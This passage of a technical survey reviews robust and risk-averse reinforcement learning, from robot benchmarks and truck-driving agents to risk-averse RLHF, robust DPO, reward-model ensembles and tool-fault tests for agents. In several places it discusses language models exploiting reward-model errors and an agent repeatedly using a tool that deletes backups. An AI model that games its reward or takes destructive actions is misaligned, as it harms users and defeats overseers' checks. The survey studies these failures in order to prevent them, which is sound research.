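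RARL's training is also unstable. The network that estimates the value of the robot's situation receives no information about the current disturbance, so the environment seems to keep changing as the opponent learns. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) gives this explanation and proposes M2TD3, which takes the disturbance into account when estimating value. The paper also adapts RARL so that the opponent picks the uncertain physical parameters, which gives both methods the same worst-case objective.

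*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports worst-case scores for both methods and for domain randomisation, which randomly varies the physical parameters during training and maximises the average return. Each score is the mean of ten training runs.

| Task | Varied parameters | M2TD3 | Domain randomisation | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 2 | 4.13 | 1.64 | −1.77 |
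| Ant (four legs) | 3 | 0.10 | −0.32 | −2.38 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 2.61 | 2.12 | −0.70 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.93 | 1.09 | −0.81 |
| Hopper | 2 | 5.33 | 4.68 | 3.34 |

Domain randomisation had better worst-case performance than RARL on all five tasks, even though it optimises only average performance. Since M2TD3 did well with a worst-case objective, RARL's poor results seem to come from how it trains. The RARL version tested here used a different learning algorithm from the original, so its scores don't directly contradict the 2017 results. They do show that an agent trained on a robust objective can end up less robust than one trained on average performance.

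If an agent faces the same kind of opponent in training and testing, a good score may mean only that it has learned to handle that opponent. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) therefore removes all learned opponents before testing. Its controllers balance a single or double pendulum. In training, the opponent can push the single pendulum with a force of up to 2.5 in either direction. One series of tests applies a constant sideways force of up to 6, and another changes the masses and applies no force. The ordinary controller also trains under random pushes, so the comparison can separate the benefit of training against an opponent from the benefit of random pushes.

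The same tests include two methods in which the opponent interferes with the controller's actions. In one, the opponent's action replaces the controller's with a fixed probability ρ, and in the other the two actions are blended. The first method gives the opponent part of the power of a total-variation adversary. The opponent can redirect a fraction ρ of the probability, but only to outcomes that some available action could cause.

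### Learned models that disagree

The agents so far trained in simulators that somebody had written. 1R2R, the method mentioned earlier that applies a risk measure to the disagreement among learned models, trains on stored data instead. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, designed it to guard against both the models' errors and ordinary chance. It works as follows:

1. Train several neural networks on the data. Each predicts a normal distribution for the next state.
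2. Start from a state in the data, let the policy choose an action, and draw a set of candidate next states from the networks' combined predictions.
3. Reweight the candidates with the chosen risk measure. With CVaR at α = 0.1, only the tenth with the lowest values remain.
4. Pick one of the remaining candidates, add the transition to a synthetic dataset, and continue from there for a few steps.
5. Improve the policy on a mixture of real and synthetic transitions, and repeat from step 2.

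Where the networks disagree, the candidates are widely scattered, so the worst of them are bad and the policy learns to avoid the action. Rigter and colleagues worked out the size of this effect for a simple case. Suppose each network predicts a next state with standard deviation σ_A, which represents chance. Suppose also that the networks' mean predictions are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation σ_E, which represents disagreement. The combined prediction then has variance σ_A² + σ_E². If the value of the next state changes by K for each unit of change in the state, then

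CVaR = value at the mean prediction − c|K| √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

where c depends only on α and is about 1.755 at α = 0.1.

With K = 1, σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4, the penalty is 1.755 × 5, or about 8.8. A thoroughly tested action with σ_A = 5 and no disagreement gets the same penalty. 1R2R therefore penalizes known and unknown odds equally when the total spread is equal, as the other risk measures did for a single use of tool B. Because the two variances are added together, a large variance from chance can also hide disagreement. A disagreement of 5 adds 8.8 to the penalty in a deterministic environment, but only 1.8 in one where chance already contributes a standard deviation of 12.

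One small example shows both effects of the penalty. An agent chooses a number as its action, and its reward is the state that follows. With ordinary training on the learned model, the agent chose 1, an action outside the data. Among the actions in the data, 0.4 had the highest expected value, but its results varied widely. The risk-averse agent chose −0.35, which was in the data and had steadier results.

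On deterministic robot tasks, any benefit from risk aversion has to come from avoiding the model's mistakes, because the environment has no randomness. Without the reweighting, the value estimates diverged for two of the three robots when the data came from random behaviour. With the reweighting, 1R2R did better than most competing methods but was not the best. On data from a moderately good policy, it scored 74.5, 80.2 and 63.9 for the three robots, while RAMBO, a robust method by the same three researchers, scored 77.6, 92.8 and 86.9. RAMBO keeps the expected return as its objective but trains on pessimistic transitions.

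Two stochastic tasks allow a more direct comparison of the two kinds of caution. In one, the agent must exchange 100 units of a currency before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates. In the other, it sets the doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varies from step to step. CODAC, an earlier risk-sensitive method, learns the distribution of returns and lowers its estimates for unfamiliar actions.

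| Method | Currency: worst tenth | Currency: mean | HIV: worst tenth | HIV: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |

In the currency task, the robust method did no better in the worst tenth of episodes than training without risk aversion. This fits its objective, which is neutral toward known risks such as a fluctuating exchange rate. A single network with CVaR got almost the full benefit, so disagreement between models mattered little. In the HIV task, 1R2R and RAMBO performed almost equally well, and both did much better than 1R2R without risk aversion, whose results varied greatly between training runs. Avoiding the model's errors was probably the larger problem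 there.

Rigter and colleagues also added random forces to the hopping and walking robots. They report that 1R2R had the best CVaR when trained on data from a moderately good policy or on data recorded while such a policy was learning. Their scores support this only for the second kind of data. With strong forces and data from a moderately good policy, 1R2R scored 19.4 for the walking robot, while TD3+BC, a simple method without risk aversion, scored 48.2.

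Each agent acted in the same environment that had produced its data, so the results cover unfamiliar actions but not changed dynamics. The researchers also tuned every method by running it in that environment, which a designer with only stored data could not do. 1R2R optimises an iterated risk measure, while the tests measure static CVaR, so the α that gives the best score has no simple interpretation.

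### Traffic faster than in training

Adding the two variances is convenient, but it hides which one is large. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) measure them separately in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*. Their agent drives a simulated 12-metre truck through an intersection where obstacles hide some of the crossing traffic. It receives +10 for getting across and −10 for a collision or a near miss. The other cars ignore the truck, which makes collisions more common than on a real road and differences between agents easier to measure.

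The first agent learns the distribution of returns. In light traffic, the risk-neutral version crossed at full speed and collided in 10.8% of test episodes. A version trained with CVaR at α = 0.5 slowed down near the hidden area and collided in 0.1%. The average crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds.

The risk-neutral agent's choice makes sense under this reward because, with a discount factor of 0.95 per second, the delay cuts the value of a successful crossing by about a third, while a 10.8% chance of −10 instead of +10 cuts it by about 22%. Both agents had learned that a collision was possible, and they treated it differently only because their objectives differed. In denser traffic the effect was smaller but steady, with collisions falling from 1.7% at α = 1 to 0.6% at α = 0.5 and 0.2% at α = 0.1, while the crossing time rose from 33 to 45 seconds.

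Another agent uses ten networks trained on different parts of the data. Each network's output is summed with that of a second network whose random weights stay fixed. Training cancels the random contribution only where there are data, so the networks disagree about unfamiliar situations. If they disagree about the chosen action by more than a set limit, a simple backup policy takes over. It stops the truck if it can still stop before the intersection and otherwise follows the agent's choice.

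Hoel and colleagues tested this agent with crossing cars that drove at up to 25 metres per second, although none had exceeded 15 in training. They started the truck close to the intersection with a clear view, so that hidden cars would not affect the result. Without a limit on disagreement between its networks, collisions increased sharply as the cars got faster. In one episode the agent pulled out in front of a car going 23 metres per second. With a strict limit, collisions fell almost to zero, but the truck more often failed to cross within the 100 seconds allowed. The method failed with too few networks or too small a random part, because the networks' estimates then agreed even in traffic unlike any in training.

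The full method, ensemble quantile networks, combines the two ideas. Each network in the ensemble learns a distribution of returns, and the agent has one limit on the spread caused by chance and another on disagreement between the networks. The second limit helped even in familiar traffic. With only a moderate limit on the spread, the agent collided in 0.3% of episodes and took 47.2 seconds to cross. Tightening that limit eliminated the collisions but raised the crossing time to 71.1 seconds. Adding a limit on disagreement instead also eliminated them, with a crossing time of 48.9 seconds. Some dangerous situations were apparently rare enough in training that the networks still disagreed about them.

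The reported results omit the most informative comparison, which is how the CVaR-trained agent performed against faster cars. The agent's predictions for such cars would have been unreliable, but a habit of slowing down might still have helped. The ensemble agent detects unfamiliar situations and hands control to another policy, rather than optimising for the worst case. This works only if a safe backup policy exists.

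Hoel and colleagues also warn against training a risk-neutral agent and then lowering α without retraining, as an earlier driving study did. The learned distributions describe outcomes when the agent acts risk-neutrally in later steps, which it no longer does once α is lowered. In a two-step counterexample, this shortcut leads to a guaranteed return of 0, while a properly trained risk-averse agent gets a guaranteed return of 1.

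### Benchmarks with several kinds of disturbance

Each of these groups designed its own tests, which makes their results hard to compare. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) introduced the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (*RRLS*), which standardises six MuJoCo tasks. Researchers can vary one, two or three physical parameters, or let an opponent apply forces as in RARL. Some of the ranges are very wide. For example, the torso mass of a humanoid robot that has to stand up can range from 0.1 to 16.

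Zouitine and colleagues include only methods that can train throughout the range of models. They say that methods restricted to the nominal model have a firmer mathematical basis but perform worse, because they can't learn from transitions elsewhere in the range. Most of the theorems in the earlier sections concern these restricted methods. The theorems still hold, but a designer who can simulate the feared conditions directly needs them less.

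The tests still cover a narrow kind of change. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) observes that most work on randomised environments varies a few numerical parameters, such as force strength, friction, mass or the delay before an action takes effect.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark of more than 60 tasks. It can disturb the agent's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself. The disturbance can be random noise, a deliberate attack, or a change in the robot's body or surroundings, and it can occur at every step or only occasionally. One task adds a second robot arm that gets in the way of the first.

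The benchmark evaluates agents trained with the disturbance separately from agents that first encounter it during testing. Gu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to HalfCheetah's observations or actions. A standard algorithm's performance dropped quickly as the noise increased, and it dropped most when the algorithm had trained without the noise.

Methods designed for robustness had mixed results. OMPO did much worse than under stable conditions when gravity and wind varied, or when the lengths of the robot's torso and foot did. RSC was the most stable of three other methods tested on robot-arm tasks in which two features changed together, such as the distance to a door and the height of its handle. For a walking robot with safety constraints, noise during training improved the performance of one of the two algorithms tested. Gu and colleagues suggest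 that a suitable amount of disturbance may help training in general, which would fit RARL's unexpectedly high scores without disturbances.

They also had a language model choose the disturbances. It received the task description, current state and reward, and returned a false observation for the agent. These attacks harmed a four-legged robot's performance more than uniform random noise from the same range, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500. Tests with random noise can therefore overstate how safe an agent would be against a competent opponent.

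The benchmark does not yet show which kind of caution works best, because Gu and colleagues tested different algorithms on different disturbances, and none of the ten algorithms optimises CVaR or another risk measure.

### Reweighted and new environments

The experiments differ in whether the agent's training already allowed for the conditions of the test:

| Test | What changed | Allowed for in training? |
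|---|---|---|
| Grid with moved obstacles | Collisions in squares marked as free | No, but slips had a similar effect |
| EPOpt with four varied quantities | Other combinations of the same quantities | Yes |
| EPOpt with a fixed training mass | The robot's mass | No |
| RARL | Mass and friction | Only indirectly, through forces |
| 1R2R | Nothing in the environment | Yes, where the networks' predictions covered the truth |
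| Truck in normal traffic | Nothing | Yes |
| Truck in faster traffic | Speeds outside the training range | No |

The results mostly agree with the theory when training allowed for the test conditions. CVaR improved the worst outcomes of the hopper, the currency trader and the truck, but usually lowered the average or slowed the agent down. The exceptions are the mild setting of EPOpt and the weak scores of 1R2R with the walking robot, and in both cases the learning algorithm is more likely to be the cause than the objective.

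The theory gives no guarantees in the new environments, and the results depended on how the change affected the agent. Moving obstacles to new positions and altering masses made familiar movements somewhat less safe, so a policy with a margin for error could tolerate these changes. A faster car made the truck agent's predictions wrong, and the agent avoided collisions only when it had a separate measure of how much it didn't know.

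In all these experiments, the designers had already penalized the agent for the accident that the test provoked, whether a collision, a fall or a financial loss. None tested a tool like D, whose designer never listed the harm. The experiments also didn't train one agent on a risk measure and another on a matched robust objective and then test both in the same changed environment. The currency task comes closest to this comparison, but its environment stayed the same.

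## Experiments in training language models and agents

When a language model answers a question, there is almost no uncertainty about how its actions change its environment. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) treat the task as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far and an action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Adding a given token always produces the same longer text, so every transition has probability 1 and an adversary has no transition probabilities to change. The remaining uncertainty is about which prompt arrives, which answer the model samples, and whether the reward correctly measures how good the answer is.

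Researchers therefore measure risk over batches of sampled answers, and their ambiguity sets contain different mixes of prompts, groups of users or measures of reward. An agent that calls tools is closer to the clean-up example, since a booking system can fail or change. Its designer still rarely knows the transition probabilities, and usually trains or tests the agent on altered versions of the tools.

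Most of these experiments build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty discourages the language model from differing too much from its original version.

### Training on the worst answers

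Chaudhary and colleagues added CVaR to this procedure. In each round, their algorithm samples a batch of prompts, generates one answer to each, and updates the model on only the answers with the lowest returns. Like EPOpt, it starts with the whole batch. It then gradually reduces the share it keeps to α.

One test of risk-averse training used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which had to complete film reviews so that they sounded positive. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The last two figures come from three training runs each and have standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Two tasks that rewarded non-toxic text gave smaller but steadier gains, from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83. All the test prompts came from the same datasets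 as the training prompts, so the results show how the model handled the hardest prompts of a familiar kind, but not how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

The risk-averse model also did better across all prompts, which is odd because its objective gives up some average performance to improve the worst outcomes. This may be because it moved further from its starting point. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed sample of text, was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for ordinary RLHF. Ordinary RLHF might have made part of the same gain with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting point.

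The tail also depends on whether the worst answers are picked from a mixed batch or separately for each prompt. Suppose half the prompts are hard, and every answer to them scores −2. The other half are easy, and answers to them score 2 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the batch contains only answers to hard prompts, so training ignores the occasional bad answer to an easy one. If the designer calculates CVaR separately for each prompt, it is −2 for hard prompts and −1 for easy ones, and training works on the worst answers to both.

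Taking CVaR over the whole batch corresponds to an adversary that can reweight prompts as well as answers, so this version accounts for users who ask more hard questions than the training data contain. The per-prompt version corresponds to an adversary that can make bad answers more likely but can't change the mix of prompts. Neither adversary can introduce a kind of prompt that was missing from training.

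Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use the per-prompt version. (They also describe Chaudhary and colleagues' objective as per-prompt, although that algorithm picks from the whole batch.) Their model takes α as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it is without retraining. A small additional network predicts the target η in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for each prompt and α. They trained the model at five levels of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at levels in between. The table compares it with two models they trained at a single level using the earlier method. Each column gives the CVaR of the test scores at one α, and higher is better.

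| Training | Avoiding harm, α = 0.2 | Avoiding harm, α = 0.8 | Film reviews, α = 0.2 | Film reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The film reviews show the expected trade-off, although the difference at α = 0.8 is smaller than the variation between runs. In the harm task, the cautious model did better at both levels, so this measure showed no trade-off. The adjustable model roughly matched the better of the two fixed models in every column. A separate language model acting as judge mostly agreed. In the harm task, it preferred answers from models trained for exactly the right α in only 52 to 56% of comparisons.

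The adjustable model had not been trained on the risk levels in this test, but the prompts again came from the training datasets. The figures are for Pythia-70M, which is tiny by current standards. Liu and colleagues report comparable results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is about a hundred times larger.

### Changing the mix of prompts

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from the compared pairs themselves. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

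loss = −ln σ( τ ln [π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − τ ln [π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, σ is the logistic function, and τ is the weight of the drift penalty. Most papers call this weight β, but here β stands for risk aversion. The loss falls as the probability of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected one, compared with the starting model.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, minimise the highest average loss under any mix of prompts within a total-variation distance ρ of the training mix. Suppose 90% of the training prompts are about recipes, with an average loss of 0.3, and 10% are about medicines, with an average loss of 1.2. The ordinary average is 0.39. With ρ = 0.1, the worst mix allowed has 20% medical prompts and an average loss of 0.48, so training gives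 those prompts twice their ordinary weight.

The convergence proof covers log-linear policies, which are much simpler than the neural networks inside a language model. An algorithm that only reweights the collected pairs can't learn about topics missing from them, even though a total-variation ball in principle also allows prompts that the training data lack.

The set can also consist of user groups, in which case training minimises the loss for the group the model serves worst. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) and *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also build robustness into DPO, while *TPO* (2026) targets data unlike the training data. Because DPO learns from stored text, a robust version protects against changes in who asks and what they ask, but it cannot represent a change in how a tool behaves.

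### Disagreement among reward models

A reward model only estimates what people want, and a language model can learn to exploit errors in that estimate. A common remedy is to train several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree. This approach resembles the ensembles of environment models in 1R2R.

In 2024, Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores of several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three are limits or approximations of the entropic score, applied to the spread of the reward models' scores instead of the spread of returns. The entropic score approaches the mean when β is very small and the minimum when β is very large, and the variance rule is the small-β approximation used earlier.

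Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 5 and the other two give it −3, while all ten give a second answer 3:

| Rule | Disputed answer | Agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.4 | 3 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Mean − (β/2) × variance, β = 0.1 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | −2.2 | 3 |
| Mean − (β/2) × variance, β = 2 | −6.8 | 3 |
| Minimum | −3 | 3 |

Only the mean favours the disputed answer. At β = 2, the variance rule gives it a score far below the lowest from any of the ten reward models. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the models could justify such a score. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. They put its typical relative error at about 71% with five reward models.

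The minimum rule is a robust objective with a rectangular set, because it can use a different reward model for each answer. Suppose one reward model gives 10 to formal answers and 0 to chatty ones, and another does the reverse. A language model that uses each style half the time has an expected reward of 5 under either reward model, but the minimum rule gives every answer 0. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) warns that this conservatism can reduce performance.

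Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, but it summarises the experimental evidence. Coste and colleagues found that the pessimistic rules reduced exploitation of the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions, but noted that the members of an ensemble can share the same faults. If all ten reward models overrate long answers, for example, they don't disagree, and no rule in the table lowers the score. Eisenstein and colleagues also noted that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

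A designer can also train a single reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty from the reward. This steers the language model toward answers with low estimated uncertainty, but it can still learn to give answers that the reward model overrates if their estimated uncertainty is low.

### What the drift penalty protects against

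The penalty for drifting from the starting model is itself a form of robustness. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that maximising the penalised reward is the same as maximising the reward after an adversary has altered it. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for action a, with negative values for increases. Its changes must satisfy

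Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1

Under this limit, for any policy π,

E_π[r] − τ D(π‖π₀) = min over Δ of E_π[r − Δ]

The Kullback–Leibler duality behind entropic risk gives the proof. For any Δ, it implies that

E_π[Δ] ≤ τ D(π‖π₀) + τ ln Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ)

The constraint on the adversary makes the last term zero or negative, so no permitted change can lower the policy's expected reward by more than the penalty. The change Δ(a) = τ ln [π(a)/π₀(a)] lowers it by exactly the penalty. This change is permitted because the sum in the constraint then reduces to the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1.

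For example, suppose the starting model clears a disk with tool D 10% of the time and asks a person otherwise. Using D earns a reward of 10, and asking earns 3. With τ = 2, the best penalised policy uses D 79% of the time. Its expected reward is 8.5 and its penalty is 2.6, which leaves 5.9. The adversary produces the same result by lowering D's reward to 5.9 and raising the reward for asking to 5.9. It has to raise one reward to lower the other, so its worst case is an error in the two actions' relative rewards.

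The theorem keeps the transition probabilities fixed. The penalty compares the new policy with the old one and doesn't depend on what the actions do. Suppose the starting model already uses D on every disk, and a software update makes D delete backups. A model that keeps using D hasn't drifted, so its penalty is zero however much damage the update causes. Treating the damage as an error in D's reward doesn't help, because a penalty of zero allows for no loss of reward.

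Staying close to the starting model can still help if its behavior is safe in the changed environment. Brekelmans and colleagues also cite work that links policy penalties to robustness against changed dynamics, so stronger results may hold under other assumptions. But the equivalence above covers only the reward, so an RLHF designer who uses both an ensemble and a drift penalty has two protections against a faulty reward but no guarantee against faulty tools.

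### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Some recent work trains language models to seek risk so that they explore more. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the tendency of trained models to concentrate on a few kinds of answer, which can keep them from discovering better ones. Its objective gives extra weight to unusually good results. This suits mathematics problems with checkable answers, where a failed attempt does little harm and one success in many tries is enough.

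In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) use a similar objective, the expected best result of M attempts. In one of their examples, exactly one of two options gives a reward of 1, and there is a 0.75 probability that it is the first. An agent with one attempt should always pick the first option. An agent with two attempts does best by picking the first option 75% of the time, which gives it a 0.81 probability of at least one success. They tested the method on games rather than language models.

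The same objective would be dangerous for an agent that clears disks, because it would score a tool by its best result in several uses, and one success doesn't restore the files that the other uses destroyed.

### Tools that fail or change

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added faults to customer-service and function-calling tasks. The test disrupts about 40% of tool calls until it reaches a cap on the number of faults. Six kinds of fault produce a visible problem, such as a timeout, and three silently return partial, outdated or false data. Across seven models and ten sets of tasks, the success rate fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by as much as 46.7 percentage points. Models that did well without faults could still drop sharply, as MiniMax-M2.5 did on telecom tasks, from 91.2% to 71.1%.

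They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning on retail tasks that included faults. The objective was the average reward. They also gave the model a set of notes that listed alternative tools, rules for when to retry or give up, and estimates of how often an agent recovers from each error with each tool. The estimates come from counts combined with a prior, like the 5% failure rate for tool B. On 402 tasks that the model had not seen in training, the success rates were:

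| Model | Without faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Trained | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Original with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Trained with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% |

The notes helped more than the training did. In a separate comparison, the list of alternatives and the rules, which gave a plan for what to do after a failure, raised the success rate by 10.5 points on their own, while the estimated recovery rates alone added 1.7 points.

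The test tasks were new, but the tool faults were of the same nine kinds as in training. In other domains, the trained model without notes gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on function calling. Its change on telecom tasks was within the noise. Each result comes from a single training run.

*Bench2Robust* also includes training episodes in which every route to the goal is blocked, so the agent should stop and hand the task to a person. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to action C in the clean-up example. However, the agent earns no reward for stopping correctly, and the tests of the trained model exclude these episodes. Calls that end in a visible fault leave the database unchanged, so these faults waste the agent's time but destroy nothing. *Bench2Robust* warns that training an agent to persist could make it retry too often on real services.

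*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to both the simulated users and the tools. The users can be vague, change their minds or add irrelevant details, and the tools can fail or return incomplete, misleading or redundant results. Up to half of the training episodes contain noise, and the algorithm makes the noise more difficult to handle once the model succeeds almost as often with it as without it. The objective is again the average reward.

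On a separate benchmark of noisy tasks, Qwen3-32B succeeded in 31.1% of retail attempts before training, 37.7% after the same kind of reinforcement learning without noise, and 43.2% after training with noise. On airline tasks the figures were 31.5%, 39.0% and 46.0%. The test again used broadly the same kinds of disruption as the training. Training without noise produced about half of the improvement here, whereas in *Bench2Robust* ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no difference under faults. The two projects used different training tasks, so it isn't clear how much an agent can learn about handling faults without encountering any in training.

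*AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies domain randomisation, a technique from robotics, to agents. It varies the wording of requests, adds distracting tools, attaches misleading descriptions to tools and makes calls fail at run time, where robotics would vary friction and mass. RobustBench-TC, a test by Zhou and colleagues (2026), comes closer to putting agents in an unfamiliar situation. According to *Bench2Robust*, they trained agents on randomised disturbances that excluded faults in the tools' responses, then made the first tool call of every test episode fail. This kind of fault was absent from training, but a single failed call is a mild disturbance.

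Other studies test existing agents without training them. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejects tool calls with a probability of 0.1 or 0.3, which makes the tools less reliable but doesn't change what they do. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) ran seven models on 15,456 altered cases and found that changes to the tools' output did the most harm. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several more benchmarks that inject failures, along with MCP-Atlas, which runs agents against live servers. Live servers can fail in ways no designer listed, so they are a better source of unfamiliar conditions, but tests on them are harder to repeat.

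Researchers have only recently applied risk measures to tool-using agents. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) puts CVaR into the training objective of an agent that uses websites and, unusually, includes irreversible errors among the failures it aims to prevent. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead use a tail measure at run time to block risky steps by an already trained agent. They found that replacing the tail measure with an average made the agent clearly less safe under attack.

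None of these studies trains one agent on a risk-sensitive objective and another on a worst-case objective and then compares them in unfamiliar tasks.
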